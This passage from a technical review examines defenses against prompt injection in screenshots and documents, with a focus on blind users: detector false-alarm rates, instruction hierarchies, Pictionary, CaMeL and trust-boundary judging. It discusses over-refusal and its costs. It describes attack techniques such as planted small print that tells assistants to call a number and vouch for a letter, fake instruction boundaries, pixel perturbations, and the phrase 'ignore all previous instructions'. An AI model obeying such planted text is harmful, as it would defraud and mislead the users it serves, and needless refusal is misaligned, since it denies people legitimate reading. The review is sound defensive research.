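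An agent, by contrast, keeps taking screenshots of the screen it controls, without anyone choosing them. It may lose only one page to a false alarm, but a single task gives the detector many chances to raise one. If 6% of harmless screenshots set off an alarm, a task with ten of them has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes the alarms are independent, but screens from one website resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same calculation for text in *WAInjectBench*. A combination of detectors that wrongly flags 2.48% of comments and similar passages would wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages, because the average page has nearly seven such passages.

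### Why ordinary screens resemble attacks

Error messages, installation guides and forms are full of commands. *SnapGuard* searches screenshots for four kinds of wording: prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and orders that override the user's task. The expired-session window fits two of these descriptions whether or not it is genuine.

*MIRAGE* (2026) gives some evidence that commands in a screenshot make a detector more likely to flag it. The researchers planted text in phone screenshots and asked a fairly small vision-language model whether each screen was authentic. They told the model to judge only by visual signs such as fonts, colors and alignment. It still flagged 70% to 78% of the screens whose planted text urged the agent to stop, wait, go back or give an answer, but only 30% to 46% of those whose text imitated ordinary posts and captions.

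The model also flagged 35 of the 96 unaltered screens. It flagged 70% of the Spotify screens and none of the Amazon screens, though there were only about ten screens per app. Even when the researchers counted only verdicts it gave with at least 95% confidence, the model flagged a third of the unaltered screens.

A screenshot can contain the text of a real attack and still be harmless. Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, give the example of a lecture slide on AI security that quotes "ignore all previous instructions". A keyword filter would flag the slide, but Li and Li argue that a model could recognize it as teaching material from its layout. They offer the slide as an illustration, not as a test case.

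### Attacked pages and their harmless copies

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of screenshot detectors so far, appeared in October. It uses 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injected instruction. A detector therefore can't do well by learning which kinds of site attacks tend to appear on, and any harmless commands appear in both copies.

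Most of the injections (32,187) are real ones that a browser agent in public use came across between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from an earlier benchmark. Chen and colleagues kept each injection word for word, but had a language model replace the names, brands and prose around it to protect privacy. They then saved every page in four forms, including a full-page screenshot.

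Chen and colleagues tested five detectors on the screenshots. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model they trained on 29,500 of the pairs. The other four are general models given a written policy for recognizing injections. The researchers report accuracy and false positive rates. Half of the test pages contain an attack, so readers can calculate the share of attacks caught from these two figures.

| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks caught (calculated) |
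|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 6.1% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 12.5% | 23% |

GPT-5.4 nano's false positive rate is almost as low as the trained detector's, but mainly because it rarely flags anything. BrowseSafe-Guard catches far more attacks than any of the others, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection.

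The four general models are small or fairly old. Chen and colleagues tested stronger ones only on text versions of the pages, where false alarms remained common. GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more than a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 18% of the harmless pages when given their original web code, and a system that treats refusals as alarms would block those pages too.

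Real pages may cause more false alarms than these. Before accepting a pair, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check that the injection appeared in all four forms of the attacked page and that the harmless copy looked harmless in all four. They dropped the roughly 27% of pairs that failed three times, some of which may have contained harmless pages that looked like attacks. Even so, Sonnet 5 flagged 21% to 28% of the surviving harmless pages when it later received their text forms and the written policy, which suggests that the wording of a detector's instructions can matter as much as the model.

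### Smooth pictures and suspicious words

SnapGuard, from April 2026, avoids large models and takes under two seconds per image. For its visual cue, it measures how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel and calculates the variance of those changes. The variance is high on an ordinary web page, because text and photographs have many edges and the background has none. The researchers found that attacked pages tend to be smoother, so SnapGuard treats a variance below 4,450 as suspicious. Two harmless examples score 17,360 and 16,822, and two attacks score 2,672 and 457.

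The second cue is the wording. SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which can expose pale text on a pale background. It then checks both transcripts for its four kinds of phrase.

The researchers chose the visual cutoff to allow a false positive rate of 5%, but the complete detector averaged 9%, wrongly flagging 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of harmless pictures taken from web pages. It caught 66% of attacks. Without the visual cue, the average false positive rate fell to 5%, but the detector caught only 49% of attacks.

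Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which averages don't show. SnapGuard detected about 80% of the attacks from VPI-Bench, which use visible instructions, but only 13% of screenshots in which an attacker had subtly altered a product photo.

### Why published rates differ so much

SnapGuard's harmless images come from WAInjectBench, which has 948 of them (226 pictures from web pages and 722 screenshots). The screenshots show only 361 different pages, because Liu and colleagues captured each page twice, once as it normally appears and once with a numbered box around everything an agent can click.

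On these screenshots, GPT-4o raised false alarms on only two of the 722 (0.28%). It caught between 75% and 94% of four kinds of attack with visible instructions, but none of the attacks that changed pixels too slightly for people to notice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false positive rate on BrowseSafe++ was far higher, at 28%. The two tests used different models, instructions and pages, and no study has run the same detector on both sets of screenshots.

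A version of LLaVA that Liu and colleagues trained as a detector wrongly flagged 12% of the screenshots but only 0.4% of the pictures from web pages. Its harmless training examples were everyday photographs, so it may have learned that screens are unusual. When an alarm from any one of five detectors was enough to flag an image, the false alarm rate on screenshots was 16.8%. Requiring a majority to agree reduced the rate to zero, but the detectors then caught only about 1% of the attacks.

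Li and Li report the most impressive result, no false alarms on 1,072 harmless images. Their detector prompts a large vision-language model to reason about each image step by step. However, 1,000 of the images were photographs of people doing yoga, which have little in common with a screenshot of an error message. When they gave the same kind of detector 120 harmless pieces of text, two of the three models they tried flagged a quarter of them.

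In the same paper, Li and Li report that their version of SnapGuard's visual cue flagged every harmless image. This doesn't count against SnapGuard, because they used different formulas and cutoffs. Their version flags images with too much visual detail, while the original flags images with too little. Their accuracy figure also implies that most of the flagged images were the yoga photographs.

### Screens that the tests leave out

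None of these test sets consists of screenshots that people sent when asking for help. The pages in BrowseSafe++ come with tasks for an agent, and nearly half of the pages are news articles, blogs or shared documents. Its 1,566 pairs from code-hosting sites may include installation guides, and its forum pages may include questions about error messages. But a full-page capture of a forum differs from a cropped picture of one warning window, which may contain only a command and two buttons.

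The papers also don't describe any tests on screens enlarged or recolored for low vision. SnapGuard mentions rescaling and compression as things a detector must cope with, but it tests only added noise.

SnapGuard's visual score depends on the size of the differences in brightness between neighboring pixels, so inverting a screen's colors wouldn't change it. Enlarging text to four times its normal size would lower the score to roughly a quarter, because the outlines of the letters would take up about a quarter as much of the screen. The harmless page that scored 17,360 would then score about 4,300, just below the cutoff, and set off an alarm. This is only an estimate based on how the score is calculated, and it assumes that the letters stay sharp and most of the screen is blank.

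Li and Li's instructions for checking web pages could cause false alarms for other users. They tell the model to look for greenish or purple tints and unnatural grain, on the grounds that real websites favor "flat, clean colors". A screenshot from a person who tints the screen to reduce glare could fit this description, if it captures the tint. So could a blind person's phone photo of a monitor, since such photos often have grain and bands of color. BrowseSafe-Guard may raise more false alarms when text is enlarged. It cuts a long page into sections and scores the page by its most suspicious section. Enlarged text makes a page longer, which would give the detector more sections to misjudge.

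### When attacks are rare

Half of the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test contain an attack, and about 94% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms on the screenshots are correct. In ordinary use, attacks would be much rarer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 screenshots contain one. The detector catches 92.8% of attacks, so it would flag about 9 of the 10. It would also flag about 607 of the 9,990 harmless screenshots, because its false alarm rate is 6.08%. Only 9 of its 616 alarms, or 1.5%, would be correct.

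The detector wrongly flags the same proportion of harmless screenshots in this example as in the test, but there are many more harmless screenshots here. For half of its alarms to be right, about one screenshot in 16 would have to contain an attack. If attacks stayed at 10 in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% to reach the same result, 65 times lower than it is now.

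Nobody has measured how many of the screenshots people share contain attacks, but data from Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a detector's alarms are right in real use. Over about a year, an agent's built-in classifier flagged about 603,000 web pages. The researchers added some 549,000 pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates and had three models each classify every page twice. Only 58,036 pages were classified as attacks at least four times out of six. Even if the built-in classifier had flagged all of those, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been right. This figure is imprecise because the flagged pages were counted before duplicates were removed, and the classifier may have been set to flag anything doubtful.

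### What an alarm sets off

With 607 false alarms for every 9 real ones, the burden on users depends largely on how the system responds to each alarm. It can block the screenshot, warn the user, or ask for confirmation before it does something risky.

Chen and colleagues measured how blocking flagged pages affects an agent's work, though their detector scanned text rather than screenshots. They put it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which worked as an agent on 1,024 tasks. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead and continued without the page. On harmless pages, the detector raised a false alarm 6.93% of the time, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 97.85% to 91.21%, so nearly every false alarm led to an unfinished task.

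Blocking cut the success rate of the original injections from 4.00% to 1.37%. It lost 66 of every thousand harmless tasks and prevented 26 successful attacks per thousand attacked tasks. When an attacker could revise an injection up to 64 times, it prevented 94 successful attacks per thousand, but 84% of attacks still succeeded. Even if half of all tasks encountered one of the original injections, more harmless tasks would be lost than successful attacks prevented. But a successful attack can do much more harm than an unfinished task, so these counts alone aren't enough to judge whether blocking is worthwhile.

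Blocking a page can also help the attacker, because about a third of the injections in BrowseSafe++ aim to disrupt the user's task. In 14 of the successful attacks on the protected agent, the detector had blocked the page.

When a detector blocks a screenshot, the person who asked for help gets no answer. This matters most if the person is blind and a screen reader can't read the window. Yet blocking protects this person less than it protects an agent's user, because a model that only answers questions can't send an email or enter a password. The main danger is a false answer, such as an assurance that the expired-session window is genuine.

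If the model gave a warning, the user would still get an answer. The model could read out the text in the window and add that the message asks for a password and may be a scam. A false alarm would then take a few seconds of the user's time. But someone who hears 67 false warnings for each correct one will probably stop listening to them. A warning that quotes the suspicious sentence would be more useful than a general one, because the user may know whether the sentence makes sense.

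Asking the user to confirm suits agents better, because the harm usually comes from an action. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that worked from screenshots, asked the user before it completed a purchase or sent an email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that it asked in 92% of the test cases that called for confirmation. Risky actions triggered these questions, so a person who only wanted to know what a page contained would never have to answer one, even if the page was full of commands.

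In an update that May, OpenAI (2025) said Operator also had a detector that read the current screenshot and paused the agent if anything looked suspicious. This made false alarms possible again, and the user had to sort them out. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher's account of testing the product, describes pauses of 20 seconds or more, usually followed by a message that the website might contain conflicting instructions. The message didn't identify the suspicious text. A sighted user could look over the page for it, but a blind user would have had to listen to the whole page and guess.

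A system can ask the user only when both the detector has flagged the screen and the agent is about to take a risky action. If agents took such actions on one screen in 20, and false alarms were no more common on those screens, the 607 false alarms would lead to about 30 questions. The real number could be higher, since login and payment pages contain the same kinds of requests that attackers make.

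Anthropic has moved away from interrupting the user at every alarm. According to an earlier version of its developer documentation, when its classifiers found a possible injection in a screenshot, they made Claude ask the user for confirmation before the next action. According to the current version, *Computer use tool*, they make Claude check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. Claude still receives the screenshot, so the user need not lose any of the text to a false alarm. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off, for example when no person is available to answer questions.

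## Experiments with designs that read text without obeying it

Claude relies on a rule about whose instructions count when it checks whether a suspicious instruction came from the user. Under this rule, text inside an image is information and has no authority to direct Claude.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed a general version of this rule in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the developer's system prompt first, the user's message second and the output of tools, such as a web page the model has fetched, last. When two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Training GPT-3.5 on examples of these conflicts made it more resistant to attacks, including kinds that weren't in the training examples, but it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

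When a web page contained a planted instruction, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if the planted text were not there. That works when the user asks for tomorrow's weather, but a user who needs the whole text and asks what the page says would get an answer that leaves out the planted part without saying so. They worked only with typed text and left images and audio for later research.

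OpenAI has since made the ranking part of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come before developers' instructions, which come before users'. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this order, called the "chain of command". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that quoted text, images, file attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, and that a model should treat any instructions in them as information. This suits a blind reader better than training a model to answer as if the text were absent, because the model can pass that information on to the reader.

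The user can authorize the model to follow instructions in a document by saying so in the typed message. For example, someone who photographs a recipe and types "adjust the quantities the way the note at the bottom explains" wants the model to follow the note. The same exception covers typographic jailbreaks, so the model has to rely on its rules about harmful content to handle them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so text in images and files should still count as information. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful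 to what people intend. For example, a person who asks what a letter says usually wants to hear all of it.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models can fall short of it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

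### A preference for typed instructions

A model can rank sources only if it can tell them apart, and an attacker who writes a web page can imitate the marks that separate them. One common attack includes a line announcing the end of the system's instructions, followed by a fake message from the user. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, propose a boundary that is harder to fake. Their defense, Pictionary, turns untrusted typed text into pictures before the model receives it. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the blank-image experiment.)

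The idea comes from a test that involved no attacks. The researchers wrote 21 pairs of instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as replying "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", or writing about a cat or a dog. They typed one instruction and put the other in a picture, then swapped them, and also varied which came first. Given only one instruction, the six models followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or pictured. Given both, they followed the typed one more often than the pictured one, from twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6.

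The larger ratio, 300, is imprecise because each model answered only 420 queries. Kimi followed a pictured instruction about once, and a second time would have halved the ratio. But the preference for typed instructions is clear in all six models, and poor reading doesn't explain it, since the models could follow pictured instructions when they had no typed ones.

Zhang and colleagues explain that refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviors, and both are weaker when the words are in a picture. Weaker refusal helps a user who puts a forbidden request in a picture, which fits the first jailbreak tests, where pictures made attacks more successful. But a stranger who plants a command in a document needs the model to obey it, and putting the command in a picture makes that less likely.

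### Pictionary under attack

Pictionary works in the software around the model. The software draws each untrusted document as black letters on a white background and sends the picture in place of the text. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. Because the software usually can't identify which tool outputs an attacker could have written, it draws all of them. Pictionary leaves the wording unchanged, whereas QuISE edits the words that might affect an answer.

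The researchers first tried seven fixed attacks on ten models. In one benchmark, the user asks for a summary of a document and the answers to three questions about it. The document contains a command to use an unrelated tool, for instance to transfer money. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the command in 75% of cases when the document was given as text and in none when it was given as an image. Grok 4.3's rate fell only from 100% to 64.3%. The second benchmark, AgentDojo, gives agents longer tasks with bank accounts, travel bookings and office software. On those tasks, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83.1% to 41.5%. Converting the text to an image never raised the attack success rate on either benchmark.

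Attackers who know about a defense can adapt to it, so the researchers also used two automated attackers that kept revising their wording, and seven paid human experts who spent a total of 144 hours on attempts. They then ran all the attacks found this way against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and counted a case as a success for the attackers if at least one attack worked.

| Model | Typed text | Text drawn as a picture |
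|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Each model faced only about 45 cases, so the drops for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 amount to one case each. Pictionary helped most on models that resisted typed attacks poorly, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was an exception, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

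Claude Haiku 4.5's fall from 97.6% to 9.5% also depends on an unusual setting, in which the researchers told the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Under the default system prompt, none of the reported attacks worked on it, even as typed text, and it often put off financial actions when details were missing. An assistant that can ask its user questions may therefore gain much less from Pictionary than the table suggests.

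Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks on three models to compare Pictionary with DataFilter, a model that rewrites documents to remove injected instructions. DataFilter lowered attack success from 71–88% to 13–32%, but the share of cases in which the model answered all three questions about the document correctly fell by 9 to 12 percentage points. With Pictionary, attack success was 3.6% and the models answered correctly at least 99% of the time. None of these attacks was adapted to either defense. On the same benchmark, attacks adapted to pictures succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 17.8% of cases.

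### What the model loses when text becomes a picture

Drawing a document as a picture hardly affected how well models understood it. Without an attack, all ten models answered every question about the test documents correctly, whether the documents were text or pictures. On a set of customer-service conversations, three models' task completion rates were 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points lower when all their tool outputs were pictures.

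Programming was harder. On 100 tasks that required fixing real software, Kimi-K2.6 did as well with pictures as with text (65%), but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To change a line of code, the model had to quote the existing line exactly, so one wrong character made the edit fail. With pictures, the share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted line didn't match anything rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Haiku could retry failed edits, so the share of tasks it completed fell much less.

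Letters and bills also contain strings that must be copied exactly. The researchers had the models transcribe pages from the AgentDojo tests and separately scored the words that contained a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied all of these words correctly from typed text but only 92.7% from pictures. Many of the errors were in long account numbers, where the models miscounted zeros or repeated a group of digits. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on these words. Zhang and colleagues warn that such errors can appear as confident wrong answers, which a blind user would have trouble catching.

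With Pictionary, this can happen to an email that started out as accessible text. If a blind person asks an assistant for the account number in the email, the model reads the number from a picture, though the exact digits were available. The assistant's software could avoid the error by copying the number from the original text straight into the answer. The person's screen reader can still read the original email aloud.

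When the software drew a long tool output as one tall picture, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 14% of a set of office tasks, compared with 90% for typed text. Anthropic's system had rejected many of the pictures for exceeding its height limit. With the text split into separate pages, Haiku completed 99% of the tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed only 70%, compared with 83% for typed text. Using pictures also raised the price of a programming task or customer-service conversation by between 26% and 55%.

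### Text that is already in a picture

Pictionary gives no protection when the attacker's words arrive in a photograph, screenshot or scan, because the defense works by turning text into an image and these words are already in one. It therefore doesn't help with most of the material blind people photograph. Any protection they get from a model's preference for typed instructions would exist without Pictionary.

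A developer can remove that protection by accident, for example by running OCR on a photographed letter and giving the language model the transcript. Any command in the letter is then typed text, the kind models are most likely to obey. The app could still use the transcript for reading aloud, searching and checking for fraud, but give the model only the photograph or a new image of the transcript. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either arrangement.

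The preference for typed instructions also depends on how developers train their models. The researchers compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, that training raised the success rate of typed attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for attacks in images only from zero to 4.8%.

They then trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions presented as images. After this training, the success rate of attacks presented as images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models. The researchers didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as typed text, so some of the rise may have come from the models becoming more likely to follow any instruction.

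Developers have good reasons to train models this way. A student may send a screenshot of a worksheet and expect the model to do the exercises. Someone who finds typing difficult may photograph a handwritten request. An agent that operates a computer must respond to what appears on the screen, including prompts to choose a file or accept a date. Zhang and colleagues expect training for such agents to shrink the gap between typed and pictured instructions, which would weaken Pictionary on the models best at using screens.

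Blind users mostly ask a model to transcribe a letter or find the dose on a bottle, rather than to carry out commands in an image. A model can learn to do this from examples in which the right answer reports a command without carrying it out. The experiment trained models to carry out commands in images, so its result is no reason to limit training in reading. Nobody has yet reported whether training in transcription alone makes attacks through images more successful.

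### Signs that should change what an agent does

A model that only reads aloud can treat every sign as information and leave the decision to the user, but a robot has to decide whether a sign changes its task. Agents have difficulty telling signs they should heed from signs they should ignore, since both reach them as pixels in the same picture. Chang and colleagues named this problem "trust boundary confusion" in April 2026.

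The researchers tested agents built on seven models in two settings. In the first, the user asked for a change to a picture, such as pink hair, and the picture contained either a helpful notice, such as "Don't edit me", or a misleading command, such as one to make an indecent edit. In the second, a household robot was given a task, such as putting a credit card on a shelf. Signs could be helpful, such as a warning that the microwave was out of use, or misleading, such as an instruction to throw the card away. They measured whether the agent's plan moved closer to the user's request or to the words in the picture.

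Most of the models could read the signs well but didn't always use them. GPT-5 almost always kept to the user's request, following 3.7% of the helpful signs and none of the misleading ones. GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful signs and 8% of the misleading ones.

The next table shows how several defenses affected a picture-editing agent that used GPT-4o, with plain white text added to each picture.

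| Defense | Misleading commands followed | Helpful notices followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| OCR program extracts the text | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Vision-language model transcribes the text | 2.4% | 70.7% |
| Filter removes all embedded instructions and warnings | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate reading, judging and planning | 1.1% | 99.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the six existing defenses they tried lose too much useful guidance. For visible text, this is true of the filter and the OCR program. Transcription by a vision-language model increased the use of helpful notices, though it still missed more than a quarter of them.

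The other tests hid messages in pixel changes too slight for people to notice. Compressing the picture or reducing its number of colors stopped nearly all of both the misleading and the "helpful" messages. Losing the helpful ones matters little in practice, because genuine safety notices aren't hidden this way.

The researchers' own design uses three separate model calls to extract the text, judge it and plan. The judging call compares the text with the user's request and a set of safety rules. With this design, agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 97% to 100% of the helpful signs and at most 3.3% of the misleading ones. Two small open models followed about 90% of the helpful signs, but DeepSeek-VL followed only 38%.

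Extracting the text without judging it often made agents less safe. When the researchers used only the first call, which extracts the text, the share of misleading signs that agents followed rose on six of the seven models, from 5.5% to 36.0% on Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% on Claude. Pictionary's results suggest this happened because the first call turns a pictured command into typed text. With only the judging call, Gemini and Claude followed almost none of the helpful signs.

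The design was weak against the invisible pixel changes. When the attacker could tailor the changes to the exact model, 34% to 56% of the misleading messages still worked, compared with 3% to 8% after compression. This matters little to a person who photographs a paper letter, but it might matter to someone who opens an image from a website.

Chang and colleagues also tried the design on a robot arm. A user asked the robot to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. Without the defense, the robot moved the rabbit anyway, and in another trial it stopped work because a nearby artwork contained the phrase "stop look around". With the defense, it gave an alert about the paint and ignored the artwork. In a simulated drone landing, the system rejected a "Safe to land" sign because there were people on the roof. These are single demonstrations, but they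 show that the judging step can use the rest of the scene as evidence.

A photographed page often gives the judge less independent evidence, because the same stranger wrote both the claim and the text that supports it. The judge's two verdicts also suit robots better than readers. The planner sets aside the user's request and acts on the sign if the judge labels it helpful, and is told to disregard the sign if the judge labels it misleading. The experiments didn't include a user who only wanted to know what the sign said.

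Even the helpful signs give strangers a lot of power over the agent. Anyone can print "Don't edit me" on a picture, and the agent would then decline to edit it, even for the picture's owner. The researchers acknowledge that official-sounding wording may sway the judge, and they plan to compare its decisions with people's. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent would instead tell the user about the notice and let them decide, unless the edit broke some other rule.

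### Limiting actions instead of reading

All these designs rely on a model to respond well to an embedded command. A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey one, and build the system so that obeying has little effect.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and a piece of ordinary software:

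1. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. The reading model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It can't use any tools.
3. The software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks that record against security rules. If the action breaks a rule, the software stops it or asks the user.

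The planning model never receives the untrusted material, so a command in an email can't add a step to the program. It could still change the information a step uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace the address. The program would still send one document to one address, but the software would have a record that the address came from the notes, and a rule could require the user's approval before sending a private document there.

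On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Some of that gap comes from the design itself. If the user says "do what the email asks", the planning model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. Zhang and colleagues add that such designs take a lot of work to build and fit into existing products, while Pictionary needs only a program that draws text.

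The lost tasks require an agent to act, but a blind user's request to have a document read aloud needs no risky action, so the security rules wouldn't block it. The AgentDojo tasks use typed material, so the 77% doesn't show how well CaMeL would work with photographs, though a vision-language model could serve as the reading model.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover whether what the user hears is true. A hidden instruction could still make the reading model give a false summary, as in the phishing campaign aimed at inbox summaries. An app can reduce this risk by offering the full transcript with the summary, so the user can hear the original wording.

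Commercial agents use simpler limits. In September 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards for dots, agents that run all the time and work across the apps a user connects. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can write their own rules about what a dot may do by itself, and a separate check runs before it acts. A blind user could let a dot read all her mail but require her approval for calls and payments.

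### One letter under each design

Suppose the woman with the letter has an assistant that can make phone calls. The letter, supposedly from her bank, includes the line "call this number today". Small print at the bottom instructs AI assistants to call immediately and to describe the letter as verified. She photographs the letter and asks what it says.

A model that follows OpenAI's rule would read out both passages and wouldn't dial. It might also point out that a bank has no reason to address her assistant, which is the best evidence in the letter that it is a scam. But only the model's training would prevent the call. If that training had rewarded answering as if the planted text weren't there, the model might leave out the small print, and she would lose that evidence.

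Pictionary would leave the photograph unchanged. If the same message had come by email, Pictionary would turn its text into an image, and most of the tested models would then be less likely to make the phone call. The user would hear the whole message, although a weaker model might misread a digit of the phone number.

Chang and colleagues' design would extract both passages, then judge them. If the judge classed them as misleading, the planner would have to disregard the text she had asked about. If it classed them as helpful, the planner would set her question aside and might call the number. A developer could adapt the design for her by having it read her the extracted text before the judge receives it, and using the judge only for actions.

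With CaMeL, the planning model would write a program that reads the letter and speaks the text. The small print couldn't add a phone call to that program, but it might still cause the reading model to describe the letter as verified. If she then said "call them", the software would have a record that the number came from the letter, so it could read the number back to her, say where it came from and ask whether to dial. If she instead asked it to call the bank using the number in her contacts, it could dial without asking.

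## How to weigh access costs against prevented misuse

A filter or refusal rule keeps some people from reading text in order to protect them or others, so a developer has to decide how many lost readings a prevented attack is worth. A simple formula gives the number at which a defense does as much good as harm. Using it requires measuring both lost readings and prevented attacks, and many tests of defenses measure only one.

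### The break-even formula

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the blank-image experiment, give this formula:

k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (rise in false refusals / fall in harmful completions)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. The rise is how much the defense increases the refusal rate among harmless requests, and the fall is how much it reduces the rate of harmful answers among harmful requests. k* is how many times worse a harmful completion must be than a false refusal for the defense to be worth using.

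The blank image affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 much as a cautious filter might, though it wasn't a defense. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by 51 points and harmful completions fell by 18 points, a ratio of 2.83. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful (π = 1%), the image prevents 18 harmful completions and causes about 5,050 false refusals among the other 9,900 requests, or about 280 for each harmful completion prevented.

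Converting the 280 refusals into time makes their effect easier to judge. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people for *It's trained by non-disabled people*, nearly half said they needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product. If each refusal means someone spends three minutes with another app, 280 refusals take up 14 hours. An answer that helped a thief empty a pension account would be much worse than losing those 14 hours, but an answer that repeated a common insult wouldn't be. Time isn't a suitable measure if no other app can read the text.

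The next table gives k* for the three models on which the image raised refusals, at different shares of harmful requests.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise divided by fall | 2.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| k* if 10% of requests are harmful | 26 | 61 | 34 |
| k* if 1% are harmful | 280 | 670 | 380 |
| k* if 0.1% are harmful | 2,800 | 6,800 | 3,800 |

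The models differ by a factor of 2.4, while the share of harmful requests changes the result about a hundredfold. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure that share. They also prefer to report the rise and the fall separately, because the ratio becomes unstable when the fall is small. GPT-4o mini's k* of 670, for example, depends on five prevented completions per 100 harmful requests. If the image had prevented three, k* would be about 1,100.

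The same arithmetic applies to detectors. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive an equivalent equation for comparing any two classifiers. They warn against judging detectors by accuracy when attacks are rare. If harmless cases outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, a program that calls everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time. Their method also eliminates detectors that can't be the best choice at any exchange rate. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the four general models in the same test, so a developer could reject those four for those pages without choosing a value for k.

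A detector's catch rate can overstate its benefit, because many attacks would have failed anyway. With 10 attacks in 10,000 screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise 607 false alarms and catch about nine attacks, so k* is about 65. But when Chen and colleagues put their text detector in front of a working agent, blocking pages lowered task completion by 6.6 points and attack success by only 2.6 points. At the same attack frequency, k* is about 2,500. It falls to about 700 against attackers who could revise their wording, because the detector then prevented more attacks that would have succeeded.

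### The mix of requests

The figure of 280 assumes that every harmless request is borderline. If only 3% are, and the image doesn't affect the rest, the overall refusal rate rises by 3% of 51 points, or about 1.5 points. Among the 9,900 harmless requests, the image then causes about 150 false refusals instead of 5,050, and k* drops from 280 to about 8.

This is still a rough figure. Claude's refusals of neutral requests didn't rise in the experiment, but a test with 100 requests can easily miss a rise of one point, which would bring the overall increase to 2.5 points. The harmful requests in the test were also hard to tell from harmless ones. If most real harmful requests are so obvious that the model refuses them anyway, the image prevents less misuse and k* goes back up.

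The mix of requests can also change which model looks worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's k* on borderline requests alone is 380, not far from Claude's 280. But the image also raised Flash-Lite's refusals of neutral requests by 13 points. If 3% of requests were borderline, its overall refusal rate would therefore rise by about 13 points, and its k* would be about 220, compared with 8 for Claude.

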